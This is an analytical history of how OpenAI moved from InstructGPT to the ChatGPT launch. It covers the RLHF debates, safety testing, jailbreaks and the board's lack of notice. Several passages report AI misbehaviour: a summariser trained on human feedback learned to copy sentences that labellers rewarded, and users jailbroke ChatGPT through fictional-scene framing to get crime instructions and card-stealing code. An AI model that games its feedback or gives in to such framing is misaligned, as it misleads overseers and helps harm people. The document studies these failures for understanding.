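The argument resurfaced in 2025, when a forum thread, *OpenAI lied about SFT vs RLHF*, accused the company of lying about its research. A participant replied that OpenAI had not explicitly lied, but that its documentation was easy to misread and it had done little to clear up the confusion. The reply seems right. The footnote makes it hard to argue that OpenAI lied outright, but "slightly different" poorly described a method that left out reinforcement learning against a reward model. The announcement had also presented RLHF as its core technique and then said that "these InstructGPT models" were the new default.

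The difference also affects how much credit the alignment team's research deserves. The team's demonstrations and ratings improved the default, but its most sophisticated method did not reach ordinary customers until text-davinci-003. Scale AI's *How Much Better is OpenAI's Newest GPT-3 Model?* called that version "a true reinforcement learning with human feedback (RLHF) model".

### Research first, then customers

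In March 2022 OpenAI wrote that its original aim with InstructGPT had been to make progress on long-term alignment problems, and that the motive had not been commercial. A company has an obvious interest in saying this after a product succeeds, but an older document supports it. In 2019, before OpenAI had an API to improve, its *Fine-Tuning GPT-2 from Human Preferences* gave the motive for an early experiment as moving "safety techniques closer to the general task of 'machines talking to humans'".

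In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Paul Christiano (2023) also traces the work to well before the API. He says he first wrote about the approach in 2015 and began working on it at OpenAI in 2017. He considered testing it with feedback generated by a program, but his manager, Dario Amodei, persuaded him that feedback from people would be more convincing. A 2017 prototype with language models looked too weak to expand. Geoffrey Irving, another safety researcher, then built a larger team, which finished its first language-model project in 2019. Christiano took over when Irving left for DeepMind, and the team refined the method until it seemed ready for production. Some members began applying it to the product. Ryan Lowe eventually led this effort, which became a separate team.

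Alignment researchers therefore developed the method and started moving it into the product themselves. Neither OpenAI's posts nor Christiano's account identifies who decided to make InstructGPT the default. By January 2022, OpenAI had strong business reasons to do so. Ilya Sutskever told VentureBeat that "from a simple market perspective", the safer and more aligned models were doing much better.

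OpenAI also had to consider its reputation. Tech Brew's *Meet InstructGPT, OpenAI's answer to complaints about toxic language and misinformation* (2022) noted that when researchers asked GPT-3 to complete sentences containing the word "Muslims", it produced violent language in over 60% of cases. InstructGPT was a weak answer to that complaint, since OpenAI's own tests had found no reduction in bias, but it let the company tell customers and journalists that it was working on the problem.

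On the scale of staff influence, making InstructGPT the default was a design change, and an unusually large one, because it altered what the model wrote for everyone who used the default. It is much weaker evidence that staff could make OpenAI accept a commercial loss. The company gave up no sales, customers could still buy the old model, and the safety staff did not have to persuade anyone to put safety ahead of the product's growth. In the same March post, the safety staff acknowledged that safety and usefulness would not always coincide. For instance, stronger models might take longer to test, and the company would then lose "immediate opportunities for profit". The switch to InstructGPT does not show what OpenAI would do in such a case.

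Without the alignment team, OpenAI would probably still have trained a model to follow instructions, but later. Christiano thinks somebody would eventually have used RLHF. Before the switch, the FLAN and T0 projects had already trained models to follow instructions on academic language tasks. The alignment team can reasonably take credit for getting a version to customers by January 2021 and for training on real customer requests.

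### Whether commercial success helped safety

People who see the switch as progress on safety can cite both real use and laboratory tests. Researchers had long discussed how to make AI do what people intend, and now customers were using one attempt and finding its faults every day. Connor Leahy, who criticized OpenAI on other matters, called the results "impressive" and correctly predicted that RLHF would become a standard method. The paper's models invented facts less often and were less toxic when asked to be respectful, although the default model may not have matched those results exactly.

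Critics replied that a model which does what people ask is also a better product, and that better products attract money and competitors. Sutskever had told VentureBeat that alignment work would keep raising the "capability, intelligence, and scope" of OpenAI's models. Anyone who feared a race to AGI could read that as support for the critics' argument.

Christiano answered the critics in January 2023, two years after leaving OpenAI. He argued that researchers need to solve simple alignment problems before they can make much progress on hard ones. He thought few people would be persuaded that RLHF will eventually fail unless someone had built it and observed the failure. He also argued that building RLHF taught researchers how to train AI systems on expensive human judgements, which more ambitious proposals also require. In debate, for example, AI systems argue against each other to help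 a person judge an answer, and the developer still has to train them on such judgements.

He had several answers to the charge that he had sped up AI:

- Fine-tuning on good examples works nearly as well, so RLHF added little to companies' income at the time.
- Only a small share of AI researchers work on safety, so their accidental contributions to capabilities are a small share of the total.
- If developers keep models awkward to use, people will underestimate them. Progress would be slower at first and then more abrupt, when people discover what the models can do.
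- Opposing useful AI in order to slow it down is like opposing improvements to the tax code so that taxes stay painful and voters resist new ones.

The third point depends on what people do with the extra time. A commenter objected that it would be better still if everyone then agreed not to rush ahead. Christiano expects most effective safety work to happen once researchers have systems much closer to being dangerous, so he values early delay less than his critics do. People who think theoretical work could make substantial progress now, or that governments could use the time to regulate, have more reason to want the delay.

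The most detailed reply came from Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, the forum where Christiano published his post. Habryka argued that RLHF had made ChatGPT a success, that ChatGPT was equivalent to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities, and that at least half of its impact was due to RLHF. Christiano thought a chatbot trained on good example conversations would have had a very similar effect. He thought ChatGPT became popular because it was easy to access, was built for conversation, and showed the public progress they had missed.

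Once the two compared definitions, their disagreement about money shrank. Habryka was counting total AI investment of $200 billion to $500 billion in 2023, so $10 billion was an increase of 2% to 5%. Christiano said he could probably accept that figure for ChatGPT as a whole. They still differed about time, and neither had measurements to support his estimate. Christiano guessed that ChatGPT's release had brought AGI one to four weeks closer. Habryka guessed 8 to 16 weeks, because he expected the new money to go more directly into building AGI and feared a race between Google and Microsoft.

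The history of the default model partly supports Christiano. Customers moved to InstructGPT in large numbers when it had not been trained with reinforcement learning in the paper's sense, so the simpler method was good enough to sell. He also cited comparisons between text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 that suggested only modest gains from RLHF.

But such comparisons mostly measure average quality, and a company deciding whether to launch a chatbot may care more about its worst answers. One commenter suggested that RLHF helps more with avoiding bad responses than with producing good ones. Habryka cited Sydney, Microsoft's chatbot of early 2023, which behaved so badly that he called it "economically unviable". He believed, based on another writer's guess, that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF. A participant answered that Microsoft had probably just trained it poorly, since text-davinci-002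 did not repeat itself as Sydney did. The example doesn't show how much RLHF contributed, but the distinction between average and worst answers is a serious problem for Christiano's claim that RLHF hardly mattered commercially.

Another critic argued that Christiano's work had either made no difference, because companies would have adopted RLHF anyway, or sped up AI, because they wouldn't have. Christiano replied that doing something sooner matters, and that any harm has to be weighed against the benefits. This answers the dilemma as stated, but it also means that starting sooner brings forward commercial use as well as safety research.

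Christiano conceded more about the benefits. He had expected debate and similar methods to start working on models about the size of curie, and was wrong by a factor of around a hundred. Most of the follow-up research worked badly even on GPT-3, so the alignment team could have waited for others to develop RLHF and spent those years on something else. This is probably the best argument against the project's value for safety, because someone can accept his estimate of the harm and still doubt the benefit of starting early. He guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models from 2017 to 2020 had brought powerful AI closer by perhaps a few days, so even a small benefit could outweigh the harm.

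### What human feedback could not fix

Before it had customers, OpenAI had seen that the method could teach a model to do what labellers rewarded rather than what researchers wanted. In the 2019 experiment, researchers used 60,000 human judgements to train GPT-2 to summarise texts. They had asked labellers to check for accuracy, and labellers preferred summaries that copied whole sentences, so the model learned to copy. OpenAI reported that only 2.5% of the sentences in the model's summaries of news articles were new, compared with 83.6% for a model fine-tuned on example summaries.

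Training on people's preferences also makes a model's writing less varied. A base model asked to begin a story ten times may write ten different openings, while a model trained towards highly rated answers may keep writing the same one or two. Janus called this mode collapse and found it in models trained with RLHF as well as in text-davinci-002. Christiano agreed that variety was lost but considered the loss intentional. It can help a customer who wants a reliable answer, though a novelist may prefer the base model.

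Christiano's biggest worry about RLHF is its limits with more capable systems. People can train a model only on what they are able to judge, and some answers look fine but are wrong. A labeller can check a two-sentence account of the Moon landing, but would struggle with a long scientific argument or a plan whose consequences take years to appear. A system might also behave well during training and cause harm later, too quickly for anyone to correct it. Christiano always regarded RLHF as a first step towards methods that deal with these problems, and wrote that progress on RLHF should not automatically count as progress on alignment.

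Developers have since added other kinds of training. *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (Lambert and Timbers, 2026) describes the InstructGPT sequence of demonstrations, reward model and reinforcement learning as the standard recipe of 2022 and 2023. By 2024, published recipes included reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the result, for example by comparing a mathematical answer with the correct one. In 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek made large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning central to its R1 model. A confident tone does not affect whether an answer passes a program's check, but this method needs tasks with checkable answers, and most of what InstructGPT's customers had asked for was open-ended writing.

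## Launching ChatGPT as a research preview

*The inside story of ChatGPT* (Kahn, 2023) reports that an OpenAI team began building the chatbot in early 2022 because conversation suits reinforcement learning. People's replies keep showing whether the last answer was any good. But early testers did not take to it. Greg Brockman, by then OpenAI's president, told Kahn that the testers weren't sure what they were supposed to talk to it about. OpenAI set the general chatbot aside and tried to build expert chatbots for particular professions, but lacked the right data to train them. In November it went back to the general chatbot and released it to the public, a decision Brockman described as almost a "Hail Mary".

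### The choice in November 2022

Most of OpenAI was preparing to launch GPT-4 when the plan changed, according to a New York Times column by Kevin Roose, reprinted in full in *ChatGPT Is Kicking Off an A.I. Arms Race!* (Picciano, 2023). After months of testing, GPT-4 was nearly ready, and OpenAI intended to release it in early 2023 with a few chatbots that would let people try it. In mid-November, an executive told employees to release a free chatbot in two weeks. It would run on GPT-3.5, an improved version of GPT-3 that had finished training early in 2022 and was already available to customers through the API. ChatGPT went online thirteen days later.

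OpenAI had three obvious options:

| Option | In its favour | Against it |
|---|---|---|
| Wait for a GPT-4 chatbot in early 2023 | A better product, and more time to prepare | A rival might launch first, and the public would meet a much stronger model without any practice |
| Keep testing with selected users | Few people to watch, and easy to stop | A small group finds fewer faults, and testers had shown only mild interest |
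| Release the GPT-3.5 chatbot to everyone | Feedback from many kinds of people before GPT-4, and a lead over rivals | About two weeks to prepare, and no control over who signed up |

Earlier that year, OpenAI had taken an intermediate approach with DALL·E 2, opening access in stages. Neither Roose nor Kahn mentions anyone proposing this for ChatGPT.

Roose's sources said the plan changed because some executives feared that a rival would upstage OpenAI with a chatbot before GPT-4 was out, and because they thought feedback on an old model would help them improve the new one. According to Hao's *Empire of AI*, the rival was Anthropic. OpenAI's leaders had heard that it was about to release a chatbot, and they gave their staff two weeks to release one first. The rumour was false. Anthropic did have a chatbot, Claude, but was keeping it from the public to avoid feeding the hype about AI, according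 to a later paper co-written by Helen Toner, then an OpenAI director. OpenAI was hurrying to beat a competitor even though its Charter had warned of a race that left no time for safety precautions.

Other evidence also points to competition. Forbes, quoted in Willison (2025), reported that OpenAI reversed course after the expert chatbots failed to catch on internally and while tools such as Stable Diffusion were attracting many people to AI. An email Altman sent to the board on 1 October concerns a different product, but it is firmer evidence of his thinking because he wrote it before the decision. He wanted to release a small model, about as capable as GPT-3, that people could run on their own computers, and to do it "before Stability or someone else does". He thought this would discourage others from releasing similar models and make it harder for new projects to raise money. Willison (2026)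 reproduces the email, which became public through Musk's lawsuit.

Fear of a rival explains why OpenAI opened the chatbot to everyone at once better than the wish for feedback does. OpenAI probably did want feedback, since GPT-4 was due within months and every week of delay left less time to use what people reported. But it could have learned a great deal from, say, 50,000 invited users.

Kahn suggests that fundraising may have been another motive. OpenAI was raising funds at the time, and in January Microsoft committed up to $10 billion more. The company called the timing coincidental. It needed cash, since documents seen by Fortune projected a loss of about $545 million for 2022 on revenue of just under $30 million. But its executives expected little interest in ChatGPT, so they are unlikely to have launched it to impress investors.

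### What took months and what took two weeks

Accounts differ on how long OpenAI spent preparing ChatGPT. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who worked on it, said the company had tested earlier versions with outsiders for a few months. Brockman also spoke of months of testing, according to IoT World Today's *The Story Behind ChatGPT* (2023). OpenAI wanted to avoid a repeat of Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft had withdrawn soon after its release because of its racist output. But Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, said on the company's podcast (OpenAI, 2025) that he thought "we hadn't started on the project yet" weeks before the launch.

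By November the model already existed, and OpenAI had built a chat interface earlier that year for a demonstration to Bill Gates, according to Business Insider's *OpenAI's president had no idea ChatGPT would be such a hit* (2023). OpenAI's staff still had to turn them into a public website. They therefore had months to find faults in the chatbot's answers, but only about two weeks to prepare for its users.

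The approaching holidays gave everyone a deadline, and Turley's team kept the product small to save time. The team left out chat history, although it expected people to want it. About a day before the launch, it shortened the name from "Chat with GPT-3.5" to ChatGPT. Turley recalled the temptation to train for two more weeks to get a better model. He was glad OpenAI released the model it had instead, because it got so much feedback from doing so.

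Accounts of what the testers thought are hard to reconcile. Schulman said they had "positive impressions", and Liam Fedus, another researcher on the project, said the private beta had made the team confident that people might enjoy the chatbot, but Brockman described testers who didn't know what to say to it. The three may have been talking about different groups or different versions. Their comments are about whether people liked the chatbot, and don't show whether testers tried to make it do harm.

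### What "low-key research preview" meant

Andrew Mayne, the podcast's host, remembered a meeting before the launch about "the low key research preview". OpenAI expected a modest response and announced ChatGPT in a blog post, without a press campaign. By Hao's account, it prepared enough capacity for 100,000 users.

OpenAI (2022) said in its launch post that ChatGPT would be free during the research preview, and that it wanted to learn about the system's strengths and weaknesses. Users could report bad answers through the website, along with harmless content that the filter had blocked and harmful content that it had missed. OpenAI was most interested in harmful answers that could come up in ordinary use, when nobody was trying to trick the model. It ran a contest offering up to $500 in API credits for the best reports, and cited earlier work on rewarding people who find harms in algorithms,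 including a 2020 paper by Brundage, Krueger and others.

On Twitter, Altman called ChatGPT "an early demo of what's possible" and "very much a research release". VentureBeat also described it as an early demo, with some safeguards, and The Decoder's *ChatGPT is a GPT-3 chatbot from OpenAI that you can test now* (2022) quoted Altman and compared the chatbot with Sparrow, a similar research system from DeepMind. Anyone in the countries OpenAI served could open an account, although readers of these descriptions could easily have concluded that OpenAI was showing its work to people who follow AI research.

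ChatGPT's makers thought of it as an old model with a better interface. Schulman said its raw abilities on standard tests did not differ much from those of the models in the API, and Fedus said the team "didn't want to oversell it as a big fundamental advance". OpenAI warned in the launch post that ChatGPT sometimes wrote convincing nonsense, gave different answers when a user rephrased a question, talked too much, guessed what an unclear question meant instead of asking, and sometimes followed harmful instructions.

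### Safety work on the model

OpenAI trained ChatGPT much as it had trained the InstructGPT models in its research paper. Contractors wrote whole conversations, playing both the user and the assistant, with suggestions from a model. OpenAI mixed these with the InstructGPT data, which it had converted into dialogue, and fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on the result. The contractors then chatted with the model. OpenAI picked some of the model's messages at random, had it write several alternatives to each, and asked the contractors to rank them. It used the rankings to train reward models, fine-tuned the model against these with PPO, and repeated the process several times. ChatGPT users therefore got a model trained with reinforcement learning, which most API customers had not had.

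The most important change for safety was that ChatGPT refused some requests. InstructGPT had usually done whatever users asked, because its labellers had put helpfulness first. Jan Leike, the head of alignment, said in *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built* (Heaven, 2023) that ChatGPT had to write a refusal when asked for something it was not supposed to do. It also had to make clear that it was an AI system and claim no abilities it lacked. Agarwal, the policy researcher, said in the same interview that the model had "automatically learned refusal behavior" from people's preferences.

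The word "automatically" probably understates the staff's role. Some habits were unplanned. For instance, the model often began with "As a language model trained by OpenAI" because raters liked it. But training on people's preferences doesn't always teach a model to refuse, since InstructGPT was trained that way too and had given advice on shoplifting. Agarwal mentioned a list of criteria for ChatGPT's raters, and somebody at OpenAI must have decided that a good refusal should count in the model's favour. The InstructGPT team had left refusals for later versions, so ChatGPT's refusals look like a design change that came from alignment research.

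OpenAI also ran conversations through its moderation classifier to warn users or block messages. It expected the classifier to miss some unsafe content and flag some safe content. The classifier OpenAI had described in August had no category for malware, spam or deception, so the main protection against those was the model's own training.

Before the launch, OpenAI did some red-teaming, deliberately attacking the system to find its faults. Leike said that "everybody at OpenAI sat down and tried to break the model", that outside groups did the same, and that trusted users sent feedback. According to Heaven, though, the team did the same as it had done for earlier models, because it thought the bar set for them was high enough. Agarwal said the testing turned up unwanted answers, but only of kinds that GPT-3.5 also gave.

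False answers worried Schulman most. He said the team checked before the launch that ChatGPT seemed "a bit more factual and safe" than other models, "according to our limited evaluations". In the launch post, OpenAI credited RLHF with "substantial reductions in harmful and untruthful outputs" but included no test results. Schulman's more cautious claim is more believable because he helped build the chatbot and had an incentive to praise it. His claim also fits the mixed results of the InstructGPT tests.

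Executives may have made ChatGPT's safeguards looser than they would otherwise have been. Three people told Roose that some executives, including Altman, had found the restrictions on DALL·E 2 heavy-handed and paternalistic. Roose reports that OpenAI then gave ChatGPT more freedom to discuss politics, sex and religion. This was not necessarily careless, because a chatbot that refuses to discuss religion would be of little use to many people.

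### Why the risk "felt fine"

ChatGPT's makers justified the launch by comparing the chatbot with models already in use. GPT-3.5 had been available to customers for months, and Agarwal said they knew it was "already safe enough". Schulman thought a chatbot that was more accurate and safer than InstructGPT and other public models was "good to go". Agarwal said that "as a research preview", the risk "felt fine".

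The argument is sound with respect to the model's abilities. A propagandist who wanted text from GPT-3.5 could already buy it, with fewer refusals, and since 25 October had not needed approval to launch a product. The amount of text was not new either, since customers' apps were already producing billions of words a day in early 2021.

It is weaker on who would use the model. Most people had met GPT-3 inside products built by outside developers, such as a game or a tool for writing advertisements. The developer had narrowed what the product did, and OpenAI could make the developer deal with misuse or lose access. With ChatGPT, the public could type anything, and there was no outside developer to make responsible for misuse. OpenAI's own reviewers had treated this kind of open-ended use as a warning sign, and had objected when Project December let users create their own characters. ChatGPT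 had a filter, and OpenAI could see the conversations, but users could still ask it to play a character, and far more of them would try.

Comparing each model with the last one also sets a low standard. If each only has to be a little better, a fault in the first can survive every later release. OpenAI's comparisons started with GPT-3, whose training data the company admitted it had filtered too weakly.

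In the launch post, OpenAI thanked 87 people, including Leike, Lowe and Ouyang from the InstructGPT work. Of the eight people who had signed OpenAI's March report on misuse, it thanked only Agarwal and Leike; Brundage, Krueger and Adler were among the six left out. Such lists mostly credit the people who built something, so OpenAI may still have consulted the six. But the list is consistent with a launch in which alignment researchers shaped the model while the people who knew most about customers' abuse of GPT-3 played a smaller part.

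### Bets, doubts and people who did not know

Hardly anyone at OpenAI expected ChatGPT to be a success. Hao and Warzel, quoted in Willison (2023), describe a betting pool on how many people would try it in its first week, in which the highest guess was 100,000. The day before the launch, Brockman told staff to expect "no more than one tweet thread with 5k likes", according to Business Insider. Altman was less pessimistic, at least in hindsight. He said in January that he would have expected roughly a tenth of the response.

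OpenAI suffered from a shortage of servers, which supports the claim that ChatGPT's success surprised the company, though people often say this about their hits. Employees also had reasons to doubt that it would succeed. Roose mentions two earlier Meta systems, the chatbot BlenderBot, which had flopped, and Galactica, which lasted three days. Some employees worked with stronger models every day and thought that one based on two-year-old technology would bore people.

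OpenAI seems to have given too little weight to its recent experience with DALL·E 2, which had 1.5 million users by September even though most of them had come through a waiting list. A free chatbot without a waiting list could reach that size too. OpenAI needed to decide what it would do if that happened, whether or not it expected it to.

Accounts of how nervous people were differ partly because people worried about different things. Mark Chen, now OpenAI's chief research officer, told the podcast that Ilya Sutskever asked ChatGPT ten hard questions the night before the launch and found perhaps five of the answers acceptable. "There's a real decision the night before," Chen said. He and Turley describe the doubt as being about whether the chatbot was good enough to interest people. Wrong answers were also the team's main safety concern, so the result could also have been a reason to wait,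 but OpenAI went ahead. The test used only ten questions, which Sutskever had chosen to be difficult, so it gave little indication of how often an ordinary user would get a false answer.

Hao and Warzel report that a few employees were uncomfortable with rushing out a chatbot while GPT-4 was already stretching the company, though others thought GPT-3.5 had been tested enough. Agarwal and Leike expressed no such discomfort to Heaven. They were speaking on the record about a product that had become very successful, while Hao and Warzel's sources were mostly anonymous, so both groups had reason to remember events selectively.

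More damagingly, the same Atlantic passage reports that many employees who were not directly involved, "including those in safety functions", did not even realise that the launch had happened. This is hard to reconcile with Leike's claim that everybody at OpenAI had tried to break the model. Employees could have tried to break a chatbot without knowing when it would go public, and Leike may have meant everybody on the project. But OpenAI had between 300 and 400 employees at the time, and could have told them all in one message. Anyone in trust and safety who missed the launch had no chance to prepare for it or object. The board did not know in advance either, as directors later complained.

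### The first weeks

ChatGPT had a million users within five days. Turley remembers thinking on the first day that the dashboard was broken. On the second day he attributed the numbers to Japanese Reddit users, and on the third he expected the craze to pass. By the fourth he thought ChatGPT would change the world. At the Christmas party, Altman was still telling staff that interest would fade. When Brockman tweeted that month that the service had reached two million users, Altman asked him to delete the tweet, saying it was unwise to advertise such growth. By early February, more than 30 million people had used ChatGPT, and it was getting about five million visits a day.

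OpenAI could not keep the service running because it ran out of graphics processors and database connections, and some of its suppliers limited its traffic. "Nothing was really set up to run a product," Turley said. Users who could not get in saw a page with a short poem, probably by GPT-3, about the site being down. Staff relied on this page through the winter break so that they could take some time off. The outages limited how many people could use ChatGPT at once, but they affected careful users as well as abusive ones.

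Users soon found prompts, called jailbreaks, that got around the refusals. For example, if ChatGPT refused to help with a crime, a user might ask it to write a scene in which a character explains how to commit it. Heaven mentions songs about God's love for rapist priests and code for stealing credit card numbers as outputs. The moderation classifier had no category that would have caught the code.

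Leike and Agarwal said they knew before the launch that jailbreaks were possible. Agarwal played them down in one answer, saying users had to "try these convoluted methods", but admitted in another that it was "quite easy" to write prompts that got past the refusals. The second answer deserves more weight because it counts against her own work. Methods that only an expert could invent become easy for everyone once somebody posts them online, which happens quickly when there are millions of users.

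The false answers were harder to fix. OpenAI had explained three of the difficulties in its launch post:

- During reinforcement learning, the training has no source of truth to check answers against. The reward model knows only what raters liked.
- A model trained to be more cautious also declines questions it could have answered correctly.
- In demonstrations, the right answer depends on what the model knows, but the person writing it goes by what he or she knows.

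Demonstrations can also teach a model to make up facts. Suppose a contractor knows that a small town built its bridge in 1931 and writes that date in a demonstration. If the model never saw the date in training, it learns to answer such questions with a confident year, and it will make one up for the next town. The best demonstration for that model would have been "I don't know", but the contractor could not tell what the model knew.

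Meanwhile, people were relying on ChatGPT for things OpenAI had not intended. Students used it for homework within the first 24 hours. Roose reports that others used it for makeshift therapy, a use that had worried OpenAI in the case of Project December. Altman tweeted that ChatGPT was "incredibly limited" and that it was a mistake to rely on it for anything important. This was good advice, but only some users would have seen the tweet, and ChatGPT's confident tone undermined the warning.

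Agarwal said that in the weeks after the launch, OpenAI's staff went through the worst failures people had found and discussed how to fix each one. They added jailbreaks to the data for training and testing later models. They also used one chatbot to attack another and trained the second on the attacks that worked. By March 2023 OpenAI had updated ChatGPT several times. Leike hoped to make jailbreaking much harder but was not sure that it would go away entirely. Schulman admitted that he had underestimated how much people would probe the chatbot's politics. By January conservatives were complaining that it favoured the left, and he thought better choices about training data would have helped.

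Researchers worked on fixing the model's worst answers, while a very small trust and safety team was responsible for finding and stopping people who abused it. Intelligibberish (2026), a blog that summarises Hao's book, puts the team at barely a dozen people when ChatGPT became popular. The blog is a weak source for an exact number, but Hao and Warzel also called the staff small. If the figure is about right, there were more than 80,000 users per team member by the fifth day and about 2.5 million by February. Software can do most of the monitoring, but people have to investigate what it flags, write rules for cases nobody foresaw and answer appeals. In the month it launched ChatGPT, OpenAI had argued that monitoring could replace its reviews of customers' apps. It then gave the people responsible for monitoring their largest job yet, with little or no warning.

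Each side at OpenAI saw its own view confirmed. Hao told Hendrix that commercial staff took ChatGPT's popularity as proof of what they could sell. Those who feared AI pointed to users doing unexpected and sometimes abusive things with it, and said the company should slow down.

### What the label did to scrutiny

OpenAI's research preview of DALL·E 2 began in April 2022 with at most 400 people, few enough for staff to look at the pictures they made. OpenAI also called ChatGPT a research preview, but it set no limit on the number of users and named no date or result that would end the preview. It had forecast 100,000 users, and it looked for more servers when that forecast turned out to be too low.

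The "research preview" label probably did some good outside the company. It prepared users for mistakes, gave them a reason to report faults, and made it easier for OpenAI to change the model often. Launching ChatGPT as a finished assistant would have misled people more. But a warning that a product is unfinished mainly affects what its maker can be blamed for. It does little to protect a student who copies a false date and nothing to protect the target of a scam.

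OpenAI held ChatGPT to a lower standard because it was a research preview. When Agarwal said "it felt fine", she was explicitly judging it as one. By March 2023 the same answers might have worried her more, since she told Heaven that the stakes had risen and that the required behaviour depends on the setting, with a search engine having to meet different demands from a playful chatbot. By then she was calling ChatGPT "a product", and OpenAI had started selling a $20 monthly subscription to it nine weeks after the launch.

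The "research preview" label also made it seem reasonable not to brief everyone in trust and safety for a demonstration that might get 5,000 likes. If executives had described the same website as OpenAI's first mass-market chatbot, somebody would more likely have asked how many moderators it needed, what would happen if a million people came, and who could close it to new users. Nobody had to foresee ChatGPT's success to ask these questions. Answering them might have taken a week or two, but executives were convinced that Anthropic was about to launch and believed they could not spare the time.

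## Informing the board and getting approval

OpenAI's nonprofit board could have insisted on answers to those questions, but its outside directors did not know a launch was coming. The Deployment Safety Board, which OpenAI ran jointly with Microsoft, could refuse some releases but apparently had no say in this one. In practice, Altman and the executives around him decided whether to launch.

### Who could have said no in 2022

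The nonprofit board's strongest power was its ability to dismiss Altman, as it briefly did in November 2023. A chief executive who fears dismissal has a reason to consult the directors even if they never use this power, but they can object only to plans they know about.

Farrow and Marantz, quoted by Mowshowitz, report that Altman privately agreed with Brockman and Sutskever to resign as chief executive if the two of them thought it necessary. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever all confirm that the agreement existed. Brockman calls it informal and says Altman proposed it, while Altman disputes that it was a condition of getting the job. The rest of the board was alarmed when it found out. Brockman and Sutskever both knew about ChatGPT before its release, and no public account describes either of them trying to stop it.

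Safety staff had no known veto, but employees had helped to stop a plan before. Years before ChatGPT, OpenAI's executives discussed getting rival governments to compete to fund the company, and they dropped the idea after several employees talked about quitting. Page Hedley, a former policy adviser, thought Altman gave more weight to the prospect of losing staff than to the risk of a war between great powers. Staff can only apply that kind of pressure if they know about a plan and have time to organise, and some of the safety staff lacked both the knowledge and the time before ChatGPT's launch.

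### What the directors were entitled to know

No known rule required Altman to clear each product with the board. The directors were entitled to information because their job was to control the company on behalf of its mission. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, told the jury in Musk's lawsuit that a nonprofit's directors oversee its managers rather than manage it themselves, according to The Mendocino Voice. He said one of their most important duties is to choose and evaluate the chief executive. In his view, it was unacceptable for Altman not to give them complete and reliable information.

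Musk's lawyers were paying Schizer $1,500 an hour, and he based his opinions on facts they had asked him to assume. When OpenAI's lawyer objected that Schizer knew nothing about AI technology, he replied that he didn't need to in order to judge a board's responsibilities, which seems right. But directors who oversee a company without managing it do not need to hear about every software update, and his general principle does not settle whether ChatGPT was more than that.

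Altman did tell the directors about another release that autumn. In an October email about a small model for people's own computers, which Willison reproduces, he mentioned "extensive discussions" of the company's open-source strategy and promised more at the next board meeting. He had good reason to treat that model as a more serious step than ChatGPT, since OpenAI could never have withdrawn the weights once they were released. Still, the email suggests that he thought the board should hear about some release plans.

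OpenAI hurried ChatGPT's launch because it feared a rival. That was also a matter for the board, since the Charter warns about a race. A director might have cared about the hurry even if the product seemed trivial.

### What the directors said under oath

Toner first told her story publicly two years before the trial. The headline of *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired* (Hetzner, 2024) quotes her as saying "we learned about ChatGPT on Twitter". Her testimony repeated this recollection under oath, so it is not a second source.

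The jury watched her video deposition on 6 May 2026. Robertson, Lopatto and Field (2026), who covered the trial live for The Verge, report that she found out about ChatGPT from screenshots on Twitter. She wasn't surprised, because she "was used to the board not being very informed about things". She came to believe that Altman was not motivated to help the board oversee the company. Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies* (2026) describes the launch as one example in her account of a wider pattern of secrecy and resistance to oversight. Her lack of surprise supports that account, because if OpenAI had usually kept her informed, she would more likely have taken the missing notice for a mistake.

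Shivon Zilis, also a director, remembered a stronger reaction. She testified that the "entire board had voiced extreme concern" about the launch happening without any communication to the board, and that this was the first concern about Altman she had raised internally. She was not a neutral witness. Musk's team called her, his lawyers represented her, and her answers in court sometimes differed from those in her deposition. But she had sent Altman a warm message after his dismissal in 2023, so hostility towards him alone doesn't explain her testimony. She also called the launch "that whole massive thing", which was true only in hindsight, so her concern may have grown with ChatGPT's success.

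Her phrase "entire board" cannot be literally true, because Altman, Brockman and Sutskever were also directors and knew about the launch. The directors left out were from outside the company, and their role was to check the insiders.

In her deposition, which the jury saw the day after Toner's, McCauley described a problem broader than one missed announcement. She said that OpenAI's structure depended on its leaders keeping the board informed, but that the directors had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us". According to TechCrunch, she also said they had little confidence that the information they received let them make informed decisions. She concluded that governments should regulate advanced AI more strongly, since leaving such decisions to one chief executive was "very suboptimal".

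Toner and McCauley voted to remove Altman, so they had reason to emphasise whatever justified that vote. But all three women agree that the board received no notice of ChatGPT, which is a simple fact to remember. Their explanations of Altman's motives are more open to doubt.

### Altman's answer, and a better one

When Altman testified on 12 May, Musk's lawyer Steven Molo asked him whether people he had done business with had called him deceptive and a liar. "I have heard people say that," Altman replied (Bloomberg, *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*). He denied having fostered a "toxic culture of lying" (SiliconANGLE, 2026) and said, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson" (Euronews, 2026).

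These answers are about his character and don't explain why the outside directors weren't told about the launch. An honest executive might have thought it too minor to mention.

That is the more persuasive defence, and it rests on the argument ChatGPT's makers had used about its risks, that OpenAI had only put a new interface on a model already on sale. Boards normally leave such changes to managers. According to *Neuron Makers*, an online book about AI, the view that prevailed inside the company was that a demo had low stakes.

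The argument fits what executives expected at the time, a small audience and little publicity. But they also thought the launch important enough to interrupt the company's preparations for GPT-4 and give staff a two-week deadline, which they would probably not have done for a routine change to a website.

Telling the outside directors in advance probably would not have stopped the ChatGPT launch. They would have heard the same modest forecast as everyone else, and they had no obvious reason to reject it. One of them might have asked who would handle abuse, or suggested starting with a limited number of users, as OpenAI had done with DALL·E 2. Still, the fact that OpenAI did not tell them beforehand is good evidence that they had little influence over releases in 2022.

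### The Deployment Safety Board

Microsoft and OpenAI set up the Deployment Safety Board's processes in 2021, according to Microsoft's *2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response* (2023). The companies agreed on capability thresholds, and a model that crossed one needed a review before its first release or its use in a later product. Staff at both companies prepared documents for the board on how they had identified, measured and reduced the risks, including through adversarial tests and, where appropriate, outside evaluations.

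In a statement for the same summit, OpenAI (2023) said that the panel "approves decisions by either party" to deploy such models, which is a stronger role than giving advice. But the panel considered only deployment and had no say over whether to train a model.

The panel almost certainly did not review ChatGPT. OpenAI called GPT-4 "the first eligible deployment", and ChatGPT had launched months earlier on the weaker GPT-3.5. Microsoft wrote in October 2023 that the process had covered "several frontier models, including GPT-4", but the others could have come after GPT-4.

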